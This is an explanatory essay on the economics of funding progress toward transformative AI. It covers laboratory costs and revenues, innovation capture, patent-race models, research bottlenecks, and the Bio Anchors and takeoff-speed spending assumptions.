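# Will market and state incentives sustain progress to transformative AI?

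## What must be paid for, and who pays

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence able to do most human work, or to change the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did. A few companies are trying to build it, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in the United States and several smaller rivals in China. Much of their progress has come from using rapidly growing amounts of computing power, which is expensive, and the specialised laboratories have spent far more than they earned for most of their history. If transformative AI is still years away, somebody has to keep paying until it arrives, and the current funders may become unable or unwilling to do so.

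### What counts as transformative

The term "transformative AI" goes back to Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted a name for the kind of AI most worth worrying about. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defines it as AI that brings about a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because this leaves much to judgment, Karnofsky added a more detailed definition that AI could meet in any of three ways. AI systems could do everything human scientists do, unaided, to develop another technology that drives such a transition. They could perform the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs, or more than half of its wages, at roughly the cost of hiring people. Or an AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could drive the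 transition itself. Karnofsky intended the term to be looser than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a machine that can do any intellectual task a human can. A system with large gaps in its abilities could still be transformative if it were good enough at research.

Later authors proposed both looser and stricter definitions. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI*, used "transformative" for any irreversible change on the scale of electricity or the internal combustion engine, and kept "radically transformative" for change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, complained that most readers took the term to mean something like the "4th industrial revolution" of business writing, which is a far smaller change. *Redistributive Policies for the Times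 of Transformative AI* (2026) uses a strict definition, requiring machines that do every economically valuable task better than humans. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, in *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, asked economists to assume something close to that, which Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", with millions of systems working 10 to 100 times faster than people.

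Much of the disagreement arises because authors need the word for different purposes. Grant-makers rank causes by the size of their effects, economists want an assumption to put into a model, and forecasters need something they can check. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), forecasters therefore often substitute a tenfold acceleration of economic growth or the automation of a substantial fraction of cognitive work. For companies' versions, *Pathways to AGI* (2026) cites Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann, whose threshold is AI that can pass as a worker in half of all jobs, weighted by pay. It also cites leaked documents in which Microsoft and OpenAI tied AGI to $100 billion in profits.

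If transformative AI is defined by profit, any system that qualifies has already recovered its cost, which mostly hides the incentive problem. If it is defined by ability, engineers might know how to build a system whose cost no investor could recover. Recovering the cost would be especially hard on Karnofsky's scientific route, because much of the value would go to whoever used the discoveries.

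### What the money buys

Most of the money buys computing power, or "compute". Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates in *The finances of AI* that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre needs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. (A gigawatt would supply roughly 800,000 American homes.) So the owner commits nearly all of the money before the data centre has any customers. Servers, the machines that hold the chips, make up 60 per cent of the total cost of owning the site.

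A laboratory uses the compute for research on new models and for running finished models for users (inference). Training the model that eventually goes on sale accounts for a small part of research spending. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that it made up 9.6 per cent of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. For MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies that had just published accounts, they estimate 22.6 and 12.3 per cent. The rest went on experiments, synthetic training data and unreleased models. The sample is only three companies and the estimates have wide error bars, but the share was small at all three, despite their very different businesses.

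Pay for researchers and other staff is the remaining large cost. The table gives Epoch AI's cost breakdown for the three companies with usable figures. The Anthropic figures come from press reports of the company's projections and do not separate staff from other costs.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, Jan–Sept 2025 | Z.ai, Jan–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |
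| Research compute | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Running models for users | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, with other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other | – | 27% | 15% |

Spending in these periods was about twice revenue at Anthropic, six times revenue at MiniMax and more than eleven times revenue at Z.ai. Anthropic has since grown very fast, and research still takes most of its compute. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that serving customers accounted for less than a third of the company's $8.9 billion compute bill in the first half of 2026.

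Running the models is the easy part to finance, because users pay as they go and the cost falls if they leave. Research spending is a bet on a model that does not exist yet. A laboratory could cancel its research and keep selling its current product for a while, probably at a higher profit margin. Doubts about whether the money will last therefore mostly concern research compute and data centres not yet built.

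### The payers and what they want

Customers want work done for less than it would otherwise cost them. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that when Anthropic filed for a stock-market listing in October 2026, it had 11,900 business customers that each brought it more than $100,000 a year, up from 950 a year earlier. These customers pay for existing models and have no obligation to fund the next one, although a healthy margin on current sales gives Anthropic money for research.

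Hyperscalers, the few companies that own the largest data centres, supply most of the computing hardware. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent it from Microsoft, Amazon, Google and other cloud companies. These cloud companies want rental income, and some also want a stake in the AI companies they supply. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of non-voting shares, held mainly by "strategic business partners", that gives them a share of the profits without control. Google and Meta have a further motive to invest because they run their own frontier laboratories and have search and advertising businesses to defend against other companies' AI.

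Outside investors buy shares in the hope that they will be worth more later. They can accept years of losses while they still have that hope, and a large enough possible gain makes up for a low chance of getting it. Lenders get only interest and their principal back, even if AI remakes the economy, so they worry about whether the borrower's income will arrive on time. This is one reason long contracts matter so much in the industry. Tully found $630 billion in computing contracts in Anthropic's filing, of which about 70 per cent by value are non-cancellable. Borrowing also becomes more important as spending on construction outgrows income. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that capital spending at five large cloud companies would overtake their operating cash flow within months.

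Governments can pay through grants, purchases, tax relief or cheap land and power. They want military strength, tax revenue and a domestic industry, and they can buy things that have no private market. If transformative AI came through surveillance or autonomous weapons, as in Karnofsky's third description, states would probably be the main buyers.

### Expected return, capture and social return

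The expected return on a project is the gain an investor expects from it, weighted by its chance of success and discounted for delay. For example, a 10 per cent chance of $500 billion in ten years' time, discounted at 10 per cent a year, is worth about $19 billion today. If investors come to think the chance is only 5 per cent, that value falls to less than $10 billion, and a project costing $12 billion is no longer worth funding, even if the research itself has not changed.

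Capture, which economists call appropriability, is the share of an invention's total benefit that its developer keeps as profit. A developer that keeps $20 million from a model worth $100 million to the world has a capture of 20 per cent. Copying lowers capture, because when most research spending goes on finding out what works, a rival who learns the answer can avoid much of that spending. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted over 13 million exchanges from its Claude models for distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's output. They are cautious about inferring that copying reduced MiniMax's research spending. MiniMax did spend a larger share on final training, as one would expect of a company saving on experiments, but Z.ai did not.

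The private return on a project is the net gain to whoever paid for it, and the social return is the net gain to everyone. Suppose a laboratory spends $1 billion on a new method and earns $1.1 billion from it, while users and imitators gain another $5 billion. The private return is $100 million and the social return is $5.1 billion. A project can therefore be very good for the world but not profitable enough for any company to fund. The private return can also exceed the social return, if the developer profits while displaced workers bear losses that never appear in its accounts. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* predicts that the gains will go to a narrow group, such as the owners of laboratories and data centres, unless governments redistribute them. Although bleak for most people, that forecast is encouraging for investors.

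### Four ways of stopping short

The best-known way for progress to stop is an AI winter, in which funding and interest collapse together. The field has been through several. In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), Epoch AI found that the laboratories were planning projects far larger than their profits could cover, but judged, based on Anthropic's case, that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

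Funding could also stay in AI but move to narrower products. Jeff Bigham, who works on human-computer interaction at Carnegie Mellon University, called this an "AI autumn" in a 2019 blog post. According to The Next Web's *Autumn is coming* (2019), Bigham expected the hype to deflate and leave "a rich harvest" of machine learning applied to practical human problems. Spending on general ability would then fall even if total spending on AI did not, so a better warning sign would be laboratories shifting compute from research to serving customers. According to Epoch AI, the share of OpenAI's compute used for research did fall between 2024 and 2025, to about half. But OpenAI's total compute roughly quadrupled in the same year, so the amount going to research still grew. Bigham's forecast also assumed that the useful products would be narrow. Customers have since spent heavily on general models,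 and that revenue has helped to pay for research on general ability.

Physical supply may fail to grow even when money is available. High-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processor in one unit, were the tightest constraints on chip production in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Epoch AI estimates that the leading laboratories together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so they can expand for a time by taking a larger share. After that, they can grow only as fast as the chip industry does.

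People may also choose to stop, through a law, a treaty or a decision inside a company, because they think the danger outweighs the gain.

Only the winter and the autumn are failures of incentive. In a shortage, the payers are willing but cannot buy what they want, and in a deliberate halt, somebody overrules the incentive. The cases can overlap. For example, scarce chips cost more, which lowers the expected return on using them. A drop in spending could come from any of the four.

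One early attempt to put odds on these outcomes is *Possible research/forecasting questions to understand the economic value of AGI research* (2020), a short note by the user evelynciara on the Effective Altruism Forum. It observed that arguments about the risks of AGI rest on the assumption that society will stay motivated to build it. It gave a 10 per cent chance to a winter "anytime soon", 70 per cent to an eventual autumn and 20 per cent to continued investment until AGI. These were personal guesses, made without a model by someone who reported having no experience in financial analysis. The figures add up to 100 per cent even though "soon" and "eventually" are different horizons, and they leave no room for a late winter, a shortage of chips or a decision to stop.

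The note is more interesting now for the tests it proposed. These were how much OpenAI would earn by licensing GPT-3, its 2020 language model; how long OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, would take to break even; and whether Alphabet would shrink DeepMind or Microsoft would back out of its $1 billion partnership with OpenAI. The author knew of no other laboratory trying to build AGI, and both of these were far from profit. Tully records that by the first half of 2026 Anthropic, founded after the note appeared, was reporting an operating profit of $1.62 billion before share-based pay and other non-cash charges. A reader in 2020 had little reason to expect that, and the note's 20 per cent figure reflects what was known then.

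### Expected profit and fear of rivals

There are two main explanations for why developers keep spending. One is that they expect the next model to earn more than it costs. The other is that they fear being overtaken, and would pay for the next model even if it added nothing to the industry's income. Suppose two laboratories each make $10 billion a year from their present models, and a better model would cost $8 billion. If only one builds it, that laboratory takes all the customers and is left with $12 billion after paying for the model, while its rival gets nothing. If both build it, they split the market as before and are left with $2 billion each. Each laboratory makes more by building, whatever the other does, but if both build, they end up with $16 billion less between them than if neither had.

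Anthropic's filing contains both motives. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's core business plan as using AI to automate AI research, and reports its claim that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't. He also reads the company as unwilling to slow down unless the rest of the industry does too. Losing to rivals costs money, so the fear of losing is partly a concern for profit. That fear is stronger for anyone who thinks the first company to automate research could pull away from all the others.

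The two explanations predict different behaviour when returns disappoint. If developers spend because they expect a profit, they should cut back as their forecasts fall, starting with the weakest projects, whatever their competitors do. If they spend for fear that a rival will win the race, they should continue through bad results as long as their rivals do and someone will fund them. They should then stop abruptly when either condition fails. The second explanation is weakest where it relies on funders, because a bank that has lent against a data centre still wants to be repaid and gains nothing if its borrower wins.

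## Economic theory of why firms fund research

### The investment rule

A company that cares only about profit will compare what it expects to keep from a project with what the project costs. It should pay if

p × d × c × S > C.

Here p is the chance of success, and d is the discount factor, the value today of a dollar that arrives when the project succeeds. S is the social value of the invention (its total value to everyone), c is the developer's capture, and C is the cost.

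In an example with invented numbers, developers pay $1.5 trillion now for a project that, if it succeeds, produces transformative AI in five years. The AI would then be worth $500 trillion, or roughly four years of world output. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, a dollar in five years is worth 62 cents today. If the chance of success is 10 per cent, the project's expected value to the world is $31 trillion, about twenty times its cost. The developers still expect to lose money unless they keep at least 4.8 per cent of the value. With a 25 per cent chance of success, they need only 1.9 per cent. If the AI takes ten years to arrive instead of five, the required shares rise to 7.8 and 3.1 per cent.

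Innovators have usually kept very little of the value they create. *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (Nordhaus, 2005) estimates the profits that American companies earn from innovation and concludes that they are a minuscule fraction of the social return. An earlier version, from 2004, put the share at about 2.2 per cent. At that share, the project in the example breaks even on average if its chance of success is 22 per cent. It loses money at 10 per cent and makes a small profit at 25 per cent. Reasonable investors could easily disagree about whether the chance is 10 or 25 per cent.

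The 2.2 per cent figure is only a rough guide to AI. It is an average over a whole economy, in which many inventions were easy to copy once they were sold. An AI developer can sell the work its model does while keeping the model on its own servers, which ought to raise the share of the value it captures. But the figure covers all innovators together, so one laboratory among several would get only part of it.

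The rule also changes as a project goes on, because money already spent no longer counts. Suppose three of the five years have passed, the developers have spent $1 trillion, and the chance of success is still 10 per cent. They now need only $0.5 trillion more, the payoff is two years away, and the break-even capture has fallen from 4.8 to 1.2 per cent. If the three years went badly and the chance has fallen to 3 per cent, the break-even capture is 4.0 per cent, still lower than at the start. So investors who were willing to begin will often be willing to continue despite some disappointment. But they can't be sure of this in advance, and a backer who doubts that others will pay for the last stage has less reason to pay for the first.

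### What lowers capture

Arrow (1962) pointed out in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* that knowledge is hard to sell as well as easy to copy. Buyers can't judge its value until they have seen it, and by then they have it for free. Using an idea in a product reveals part of it, employees take ideas with them when they change jobs, and patents give only partial protection.

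How fast imitators arrive matters as much as whether they arrive. Suppose a developer starts out keeping 10 per cent of a steady annual benefit, and imitation takes away a fifth of its remaining share each year. At a 10 per cent discount rate, the developer captures 3.3 per cent of the invention's lifetime benefit. If imitation takes half of the remaining share each year, it captures 1.7 per cent. In the earlier example, with a 25 per cent chance of success, the developer makes money at the slower rate of imitation but not at the faster one. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, speed up imitation because they give rivals a finished product.

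Price competition can reduce the share of a research project's benefit that a firm captures, even when nobody copies its work. If two laboratories independently build equally good models, each can win customers by undercutting the other, until the price is close to the cost of running the model. Users then get nearly all of the benefit, and neither laboratory recovers its research spending.

Governments can also take a share of the gains. An ordinary profits tax discourages investment less than a special tax that falls only on the winners, because a developer that can deduct its research costs in full shares those costs with the government as well as the profits. If the special tax took half of the winners' gains, developers in the example would need to capture 9.7 per cent before tax instead of 4.8 per cent. A one-in-five chance that a state will nationalise a successful laboratory without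 compensation lowers expected capture by a fifth, and investors may think nationalisation is most likely when the AI is most valuable.

Arrow identified risk as a separate obstacle to funding research. Nobody will insure a research project against failure, because the insurance would weaken the researchers' reason to succeed. The best substitute Arrow could find was a large corporation with many projects, each small compared with its revenue, so that the successes pay for the failures. A drug company fits that description better than an AI laboratory that puts most of its money into one line of models. Arrow concluded that private firms will invest too little in research, and that the shortfall is greatest for basic research, whose output is useful mainly as an input to more research.

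### Monopolists and close rivals

Arrow also argued that a monopolist has less reason to innovate than a competitive industry. A search company with a secure profit of $50 billion a year might have the chance to build an AI assistant that would earn $60 billion a year but make its search engine obsolete. The company would gain only $10 billion a year from the invention, while an outsider with no search engine would gain the full $60 billion. Economists call this the replacement effect, because part of the monopolist's new profit only replaces its old profit.

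The effect depends on the monopolist being safe from competitors. If an outsider is going to build the assistant anyway, the search company will lose its $50 billion whether it innovates or not, so it has as much to gain from innovating as anyone. Arrow therefore considered a temporary monopoly open to newcomers closer to competition than to monopoly, and by that definition every frontier laboratory is in a competitive industry. Arrow's analysis also covered inventions that lower the cost of an existing product. For new products sold alongside the old one, *Product Innovation Incentives* shows that a monopolist can instead have more to gain than a firm that would have to compete with the old product's seller.

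More competition does not always lead to more innovation, however. Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, explain why with a model in which two firms share each industry and are either level or one step apart. A firm's incentive to innovate is the difference between its profit before and after it innovates. Suppose two level firms earn $4 billion each, and a firm one step ahead would earn $10 billion while its rival earned nothing. Getting ahead is then worth $6 billion. If a price war cuts the level firms' profit to $1 billion each, getting ahead is worth $9 billion, so they try harder to innovate. But for a firm that has already fallen behind, the price war cuts the immediate gain from catching up from $4 billion to $1 billion, so it has less immediate reason to innovate.

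More competition increases innovation where competition is weak, because firms in most industries then stay technologically level with each other for a long time. It reduces innovation where competition is already fierce, because most industries then consist of a leader and a laggard with little incentive to catch up. The result is an inverted U, which Aghion and his co-authors also found in data on 311 firms listed in London between 1973 and 1994. They measured competition by how thin profit margins were and innovation by patents, giving more weight to patents that later patents cited. Innovation peaked at about the level of competition in the median industry. They found the same shape when they used only changes in competition that came from privatisations, European trade reforms and antitrust rulings.

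For questions about AI funding, research spending would be a better measure than patents. When Aghion and colleagues used research spending, they found a curve of the same shape, but the result was not statistically significant because few British firms reported their spending before 1990. I therefore have more confidence in the mechanism than in the curve.

The mechanism fits an industry whose leading models are close in ability. Falling prices give the leading firms more reason to build the next model and firms further behind less reason to do so.

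### Patent races

Economists usually study the fear of being overtaken through patent races, in which several firms pursue a discovery and the first to make it takes most or all of the reward. In the early models, such as *Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) and *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D* (Dasgupta and Stiglitz, 1980), a firm's chance of discovery depends on its current spending, not its past spending. No firm can build a lead that would let it relax or make its rivals give up, so they all continue at full effort until one succeeds.

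These models are mainly about duplicated effort. Suppose a discovery is worth $100 billion, and a laboratory can spend $30 billion for a 50 per cent chance of making it. A second laboratory doing the same raises the chance that at least one succeeds to 75 per cent. This adds $25 billion of expected value but costs another $30 billion, so society would be better off if the second laboratory stayed out. But if the two split the prize when both succeed, the second laboratory expects to receive $37.5 billion, so it enters. Of that, $12.5 billion would otherwise have gone to the first laboratory. Dasgupta and Stiglitz found that competition in research can push innovation beyond the socially optimal level, and that the research may be too fast and take too few risks.

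In Arrow's model, firms spend too little on research because most of the benefit goes to others. Rivalry can at least partly offset this, since racing firms spend more when some of their gain is a rival's loss. *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* finds that firms may spend too much overall even when they can't keep all the benefits of their discoveries.

Later models break the race into stages, so that a firm can lead or trail. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1985) models two firms competing for a prize that goes to whichever first completes two equally difficult stages. Each firm can see the other's progress and chooses at every moment how much to spend. Spending more raises its chance of finishing the current stage, with diminishing returns. A firm increases its spending until an extra dollar brings an expected gain of only a dollar, where the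 expected gain is the increase in its chance of finishing the stage multiplied by the value it would gain by finishing.

The table applies their equations to an invented case with a $1 trillion prize and a 10 per cent discount rate. Staying in the race costs $20 billion a year before any progress, and a firm that spends $100 billion a year takes two and a half years on average to finish a stage.

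| Position in the race | Spending per firm, per year | Total per year |
|---|---|---|
| One firm with no rival, first stage | $69 billion | $69 billion |
| One firm with no rival, last stage | $100 billion | $100 billion |
| Two firms, both in the first stage | $90 billion | $180 billion |
| Two firms, one a stage ahead | Leader $146 billion, follower $55 billion | $200 billion |
| Two firms, both in the last stage | $274 billion | $547 billion |

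Even a firm with no rival spends more near the finish, because it discounts a closer prize less. Rivalry raises spending far more. When the follower catches up, both firms increase their spending sharply, because the former leader now has more to lose and the former follower has more to win. Grossman and Shapiro prove that this always happens in their model, that a leader always outspends a follower, and that two level firms spend more in the last stage than in the first. The effect of one firm first taking the lead depends on the model's parameters. The leader increased its spending in most of their simulations, and the follower did so in none.

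The follower may also quit. If staying in the race costs $40 billion a year instead of $20 billion, both firms still start, each spending $141 billion a year. As soon as one of them finishes the first stage, the other drops out, and total spending falls from $283 billion to $136 billion a year. Someone watching only the spending figures could easily mistake this drop for a loss of faith in the project, even though the prize hasn't changed and nobody has had bad news about the technology.

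Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, ask how large a lead has to be before a rival gives up. In their simplest model, experience raises a firm's chance of discovery, and the race would be profitable for one firm but not for two. Even a tiny head start then makes the follower leave at once, because both firms know that the leader will be the first to reach the point where continuing is worthwhile whatever its rival does, so the follower expects to have to leave eventually. To stay in the race, the follower needs a realistic hope of becoming the likelier winner, not just some chance of winning.

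Firms that are behind in a research race keep competing if they can overtake the leader, either through a lucky breakthrough or because the leader learns of their progress only after a delay. In a model with such a delay, firms that are tied spend heavily. A firm one step behind sometimes drops out and sometimes makes an expensive attempt to catch up, while a firm two steps behind quits. Once its rival has quit, the leader slows to the cheaper pace it would have chosen without one. On average, spending during the initial competition uses up the profit that the eventual monopolist earns.

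Chance matters for the same reason in two papers by Christopher Harris and John Vickers. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (1985) found that without uncertainty the winner often behaves as if it had no rival, and that competition affects its behaviour only in the first stage, if ever. *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987) added uncertainty and found that the leader makes the greater effort and that effort rises as the gap narrows. In the laboratory races reported in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025), people's average effort was also highest when they were tied.

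Investment in a research race can stop and restart even when no firm drops out. *Racing with a rearview mirror* (Klein, Marlats and Ménager, 2026) models a race in which results arrive some time after the investment. Investors in the model alternate between periods of falling investment and complete breaks, but the breaks disappear if the lag is short enough. AI developers also wait for results from data centres under construction and long training runs, so a pause in new spending would not necessarily mean the race is over.

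If these models are roughly right, close rivals matter a great deal for whether AI spending continues. Imitation discourages all firms from investing by reducing the share of their research's value that they capture, but it also keeps followers close enough to the leader to continue racing. If one laboratory pulled far ahead, it would probably be the only one still spending, and it would spend more slowly, provided that the investment rule still holds for that firm alone.

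AI development differs from a patent race because it has no agreed finish line, laboratories sell products at every stage, and the second-best AI model can still earn billions. These differences make quitting less attractive than it is in patent-race models. Researchers have built AI-specific versions of those models that change the prize and add the risk of an accident.

### The value of the last steps

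A patent race offers a fixed prize at the end, whereas automation brings some benefits along the way, though these can be very uneven. For example, a product might require 100 equally time-consuming tasks in fixed proportion, so that more of one task is useless without more of all the others. If machines take over 20 tasks and the workers who did them move to the other 80, each remaining task gets 1.25 times as much labour, and output rises by the same factor. In general, automating a share s of the tasks multiplies output by 1/(1−s).

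That multiplies output by 5 when machines do 80 per cent of the tasks and by 10 when they do 90 per cent. Going from 80 to 90 per cent therefore adds more output than the first 80 per cent did. Investors who judged AI by its effect at 20 per cent would badly underestimate the value of later automation.

The formula assumes that machines can do enough of the tasks they take over. At 90 per cent automation, they must do ten times as much of each task as was done before, which requires chips, electricity and buildings. Materials can also limit output. If the product contains a metal whose supply can grow by only half, output can't exceed 1.5 times its old level, however many tasks the machines do. Physical tasks may also need robots that don't exist yet, and a displaced accountant would need time to retrain as an electrician.

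Investors also face the problem that the scarce input gets most of the money. If several companies sell AI cheaply and human labour is the bottleneck, much of the extra output goes as higher wages to the people who do the remaining tasks. The last steps then raise S enormously but don't necessarily raise capture. A developer with a long lead could charge much more, which is another reason to want a long lead.

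Research also has bottlenecks of this kind. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models a research team that divides a fixed budget between people and machines. The result depends on what share of research tasks AI can do, how well it does them, and how much a weak task holds back the rest. Jones mostly uses a middle case for this last factor, in which abundant work on one task can partly make up for scarcity in another.

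If machines account for a third of research spending and become infinitely good at the tasks they already do, the formula above gives progress 1.5 times as fast with fixed proportions. In Jones's middle case, progress would be 2.25 times as fast, still a small gain for infinite ability. If AI can improve only half of those machine tasks, because the rest involve equipment such as microscopes and particle accelerators, the middle-case figure falls to 1.44.

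Taking over human tasks matters more. With infinitely capable AI, automating a quarter of human researchers' current tasks makes progress up to 4 times as fast, automating half makes it 9 times as fast, and automating 90 per cent makes it 225 times as fast. Even infinitely capable AI would have to take over slightly more than half of these tasks to produce a tenfold acceleration, which is how Jones defines transformative AI. With 80 per cent of the tasks automated, machines about ten times as productive as today's would be enough.

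Jones bases the middle case partly on an earlier study of hundreds of scientific and technical fields, which found bottlenecks of about this strength in the median field. That study examined differences between people in a team, not between machines, so its relevance to AI is uncertain. Jones also makes the more intuitive argument that a computer can do in a minute a regression that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that rate.

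This model fixes the budget, so its gains are in progress per dollar, and a higher return should attract more funding. GATE, a simulation model from Epoch AI, adds that response. Funding would be difficult in the middle period, when AI is already expensive but people still do most of the research. That period might be short in software, where nearly all the work is thinking and typing, and much longer in drug development, where experiments take up much of the time.

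### Which research gets the money

Funding could continue but go to the wrong research. Arrow argued that a company earns less from basic research, which mainly helps other researchers, than from a result it can put into a product. If general AI requires a new idea that doesn't lead directly to a product, companies may not fund the work, even if they make large profits from existing models.

Competition doesn't reliably produce enough variety in research. *The road not taken*, a theoretical paper on how rivals choose between research projects, finds that in a large class of models the market always supports too little variety in approaches to improving production. Having several laboratories do similar work isn't necessarily wasteful, since any one of them might fail. But as *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* explains, projects with highly correlated risks tend to succeed together,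 and by the same logic they tend to fail together. Five laboratories using versions of one method therefore give much less protection against a dead end than five using different methods.

The investor David Cahn makes the argument about AI in *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina*, an opinion piece on where capital should go, with no model or data behind its central claim. He argues that only AGI could justify the data centres that companies were proposing for the next decade, and that the rush to build them may make AGI less likely within ten to twenty years. In his account, laboratories hire researchers out of doctoral programmes with very large pay packages. The researchers then work to horizons of one to three years, and office politics favours fashionable ideas over odd ones. Money and talent therefore concentrate on one approach, enlarging language models and tuning them with reinforcement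 learning.

Cahn argued in part that progress in new models had tapered off, which is no longer true given the results of 2026. But the concern about variety doesn't depend on that claim, because a method can improve quickly for years and still stop short of transformative AI.

Customers now pay for general ability. A model that can plan, write software and correct its own mistakes is a better product and a step towards transformative AI, so commercial and scientific aims overlap much more than they did when AI companies sold narrow tools. The companies Denain and Wu examined used most of their research compute for work other than final training runs, including experiments, which leaves some room for trying new ideas. Chips bought for one method can often run another. If AI comes to automate AI research, as Anthropic intends, testing an unfashionable idea should become much cheaper.

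This reply is convincing for any missing ability that customers would notice within a year or two. It is much weaker for an idea that needs ten years of work before it produces anything useful. Arrow thought governments and other funders outside the profit system would have to pay for that kind of research.

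## Simulation models in which AI spending follows expected returns

Economic theory gives conditions under which a company should pay for research, but it gives few amounts and no dates. Forecasting when transformative AI will arrive requires assumptions about how much developers will spend each year. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model uses a fixed spending schedule. In Tom Davidson's 2023 model, spending accelerates once powerful people grasp what AI could be worth. Only GATE, which Epoch AI released in 2025, calculates spending from its expected return.

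### Cotra's schedule

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimates when a developer could first afford to train a transformative model. Cotra used the human brain to guess how much computation the training would need, so the model is usually called Bio Anchors. In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), an interview on the podcast AXRP, Cotra defined transformative AI as software that makes the economy grow ten times faster. *Biological Anchors*, an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, gives the headline result as a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100.

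The dates depend on three trends listed in Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*: better algorithms, cheaper computation and greater willingness to spend. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) restates Cotra's rule for spending, in which spending on the largest training run doubles every 2.5 years until it reaches 1 per cent of US GDP, then grows by 3 per cent a year. In line with this rule, Davidson puts the largest run in 2030 at about $4 billion. If spending kept doubling every 2.5 years, it would reach 1 per cent of today's US GDP, roughly $300 billion, in about 2046.

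One per cent of US GDP, about $300 billion, would pay for only a single training run. Denain and Wu estimate that final training took only 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. At that proportion, a developer training a $300 billion model would need about $3 trillion of research compute in total, or a tenth of US GDP. Developers might well put a larger share into a run of that size, but investors would still have to pay for much more than the run itself.

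Both Cotra and Davidson measure progress in effective compute, which Davidson writes as a product:

effective compute = dollars spent × computation per dollar × efficiency of algorithms

If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips provide twice the effective compute. Davidson uses continuous growth rates, so the rates of the three factors add up to the growth rate of their product. A continuous rate of 28 per cent compounds to 32 per cent over a year, or a doubling every 2.5 years.

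In Cotra's best guess, each factor initially grows at about 28 per cent a year, so effective compute grows at 84 per cent a year. Davidson calculates that a 10,000-fold increase in effective compute would then take 11 years. An increase of that size is his best guess for what separates AI that can do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks from AI that can do all of them, although anything from tenfold to 100-million-fold would not surprise him. Once spending reaches its limit and grows at only 3 per cent a year, the same 10,000-fold increase takes about 15 years.

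The spending schedule has held up well so far. Working back from $4 billion in 2030 gives about $0.8 billion for 2024, and Denain and Wu's figures imply that OpenAI spent about $0.5 billion on final training that year. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) reports that Cotra and Davidson both underestimated the growth of effective compute, mainly for reasons other than spending. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* quotes Alexander's judgement that they were "pretty close on willingness to spend" but far too low on algorithmic progress, which was 200 per cent a year rather than the predicted 30.

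However, Cotra's schedule doesn't model why anyone would spend. Spending rises whether or not the previous model made money, and it never falls. The resulting dates aren't evidence that funding will last, because Cotra assumed it would.

### Davidson's wake-up

Davidson thought spending would accelerate when major actors "wake up" to AI's value. He estimated that AI well short of human ability could add tens of trillions of dollars a year to the world economy. The world was then investing only tens of billions in AI. He expected governments, technology companies and armed forces to notice AI's potential value and raise investment as fast as they could, until it reached trillions of dollars a year. They would notice at the latest when AI was producing such sums, but impressive demonstrations would probably convince them much earlier. In the simulation, wake-up comes when AI can automate about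 6 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by what people earn from them.

The slides of *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* summarise the feedback loop in Davidson's model. Better AI automates more tasks and has more economic impact, which attracts investment that pays for still better AI. The table converts Davidson's main guesses for the period after wake-up into annual growth. He calls them "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data".

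| Spending after wake-up | Continuous rate | Growth over a year |
|---|---|---|
| Largest training run, at first | 97% | 164% |
| Largest training run, later | 22% | 25% |
| Chips worldwide | 22% | 25% |
| Hardware research | 17% | 19% |
| Software research | 25% | 28% |

The figure for chips is an estimate of how fast factories could expand, since Davidson expected supply, rather than willingness to pay, to be the limit after wake-up. He looked at the revenue growth of the chip manufacturer TSMC (14 to 29 per cent), the growth of munitions production in wartime (20 to 45 per cent) and the two to five years it takes to build a chip factory, and took a rough average. He acknowledged that a chip supply chain is much more complicated than a munitions industry, and said he would be surprised by a rate below 10 or above 40 per cent.

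The largest training run can grow faster than this at first, because a developer can use a bigger share of existing chips. Davidson expected that share to grow at 75 per cent, though he guessed 110 per cent elsewhere in his report. Adding 75 to the 22 per cent for chips gives the 97 per cent in the table. He thought a single run could realistically use up to about a tenth of the world's computing, after which it could grow only as fast as the supply of chips.

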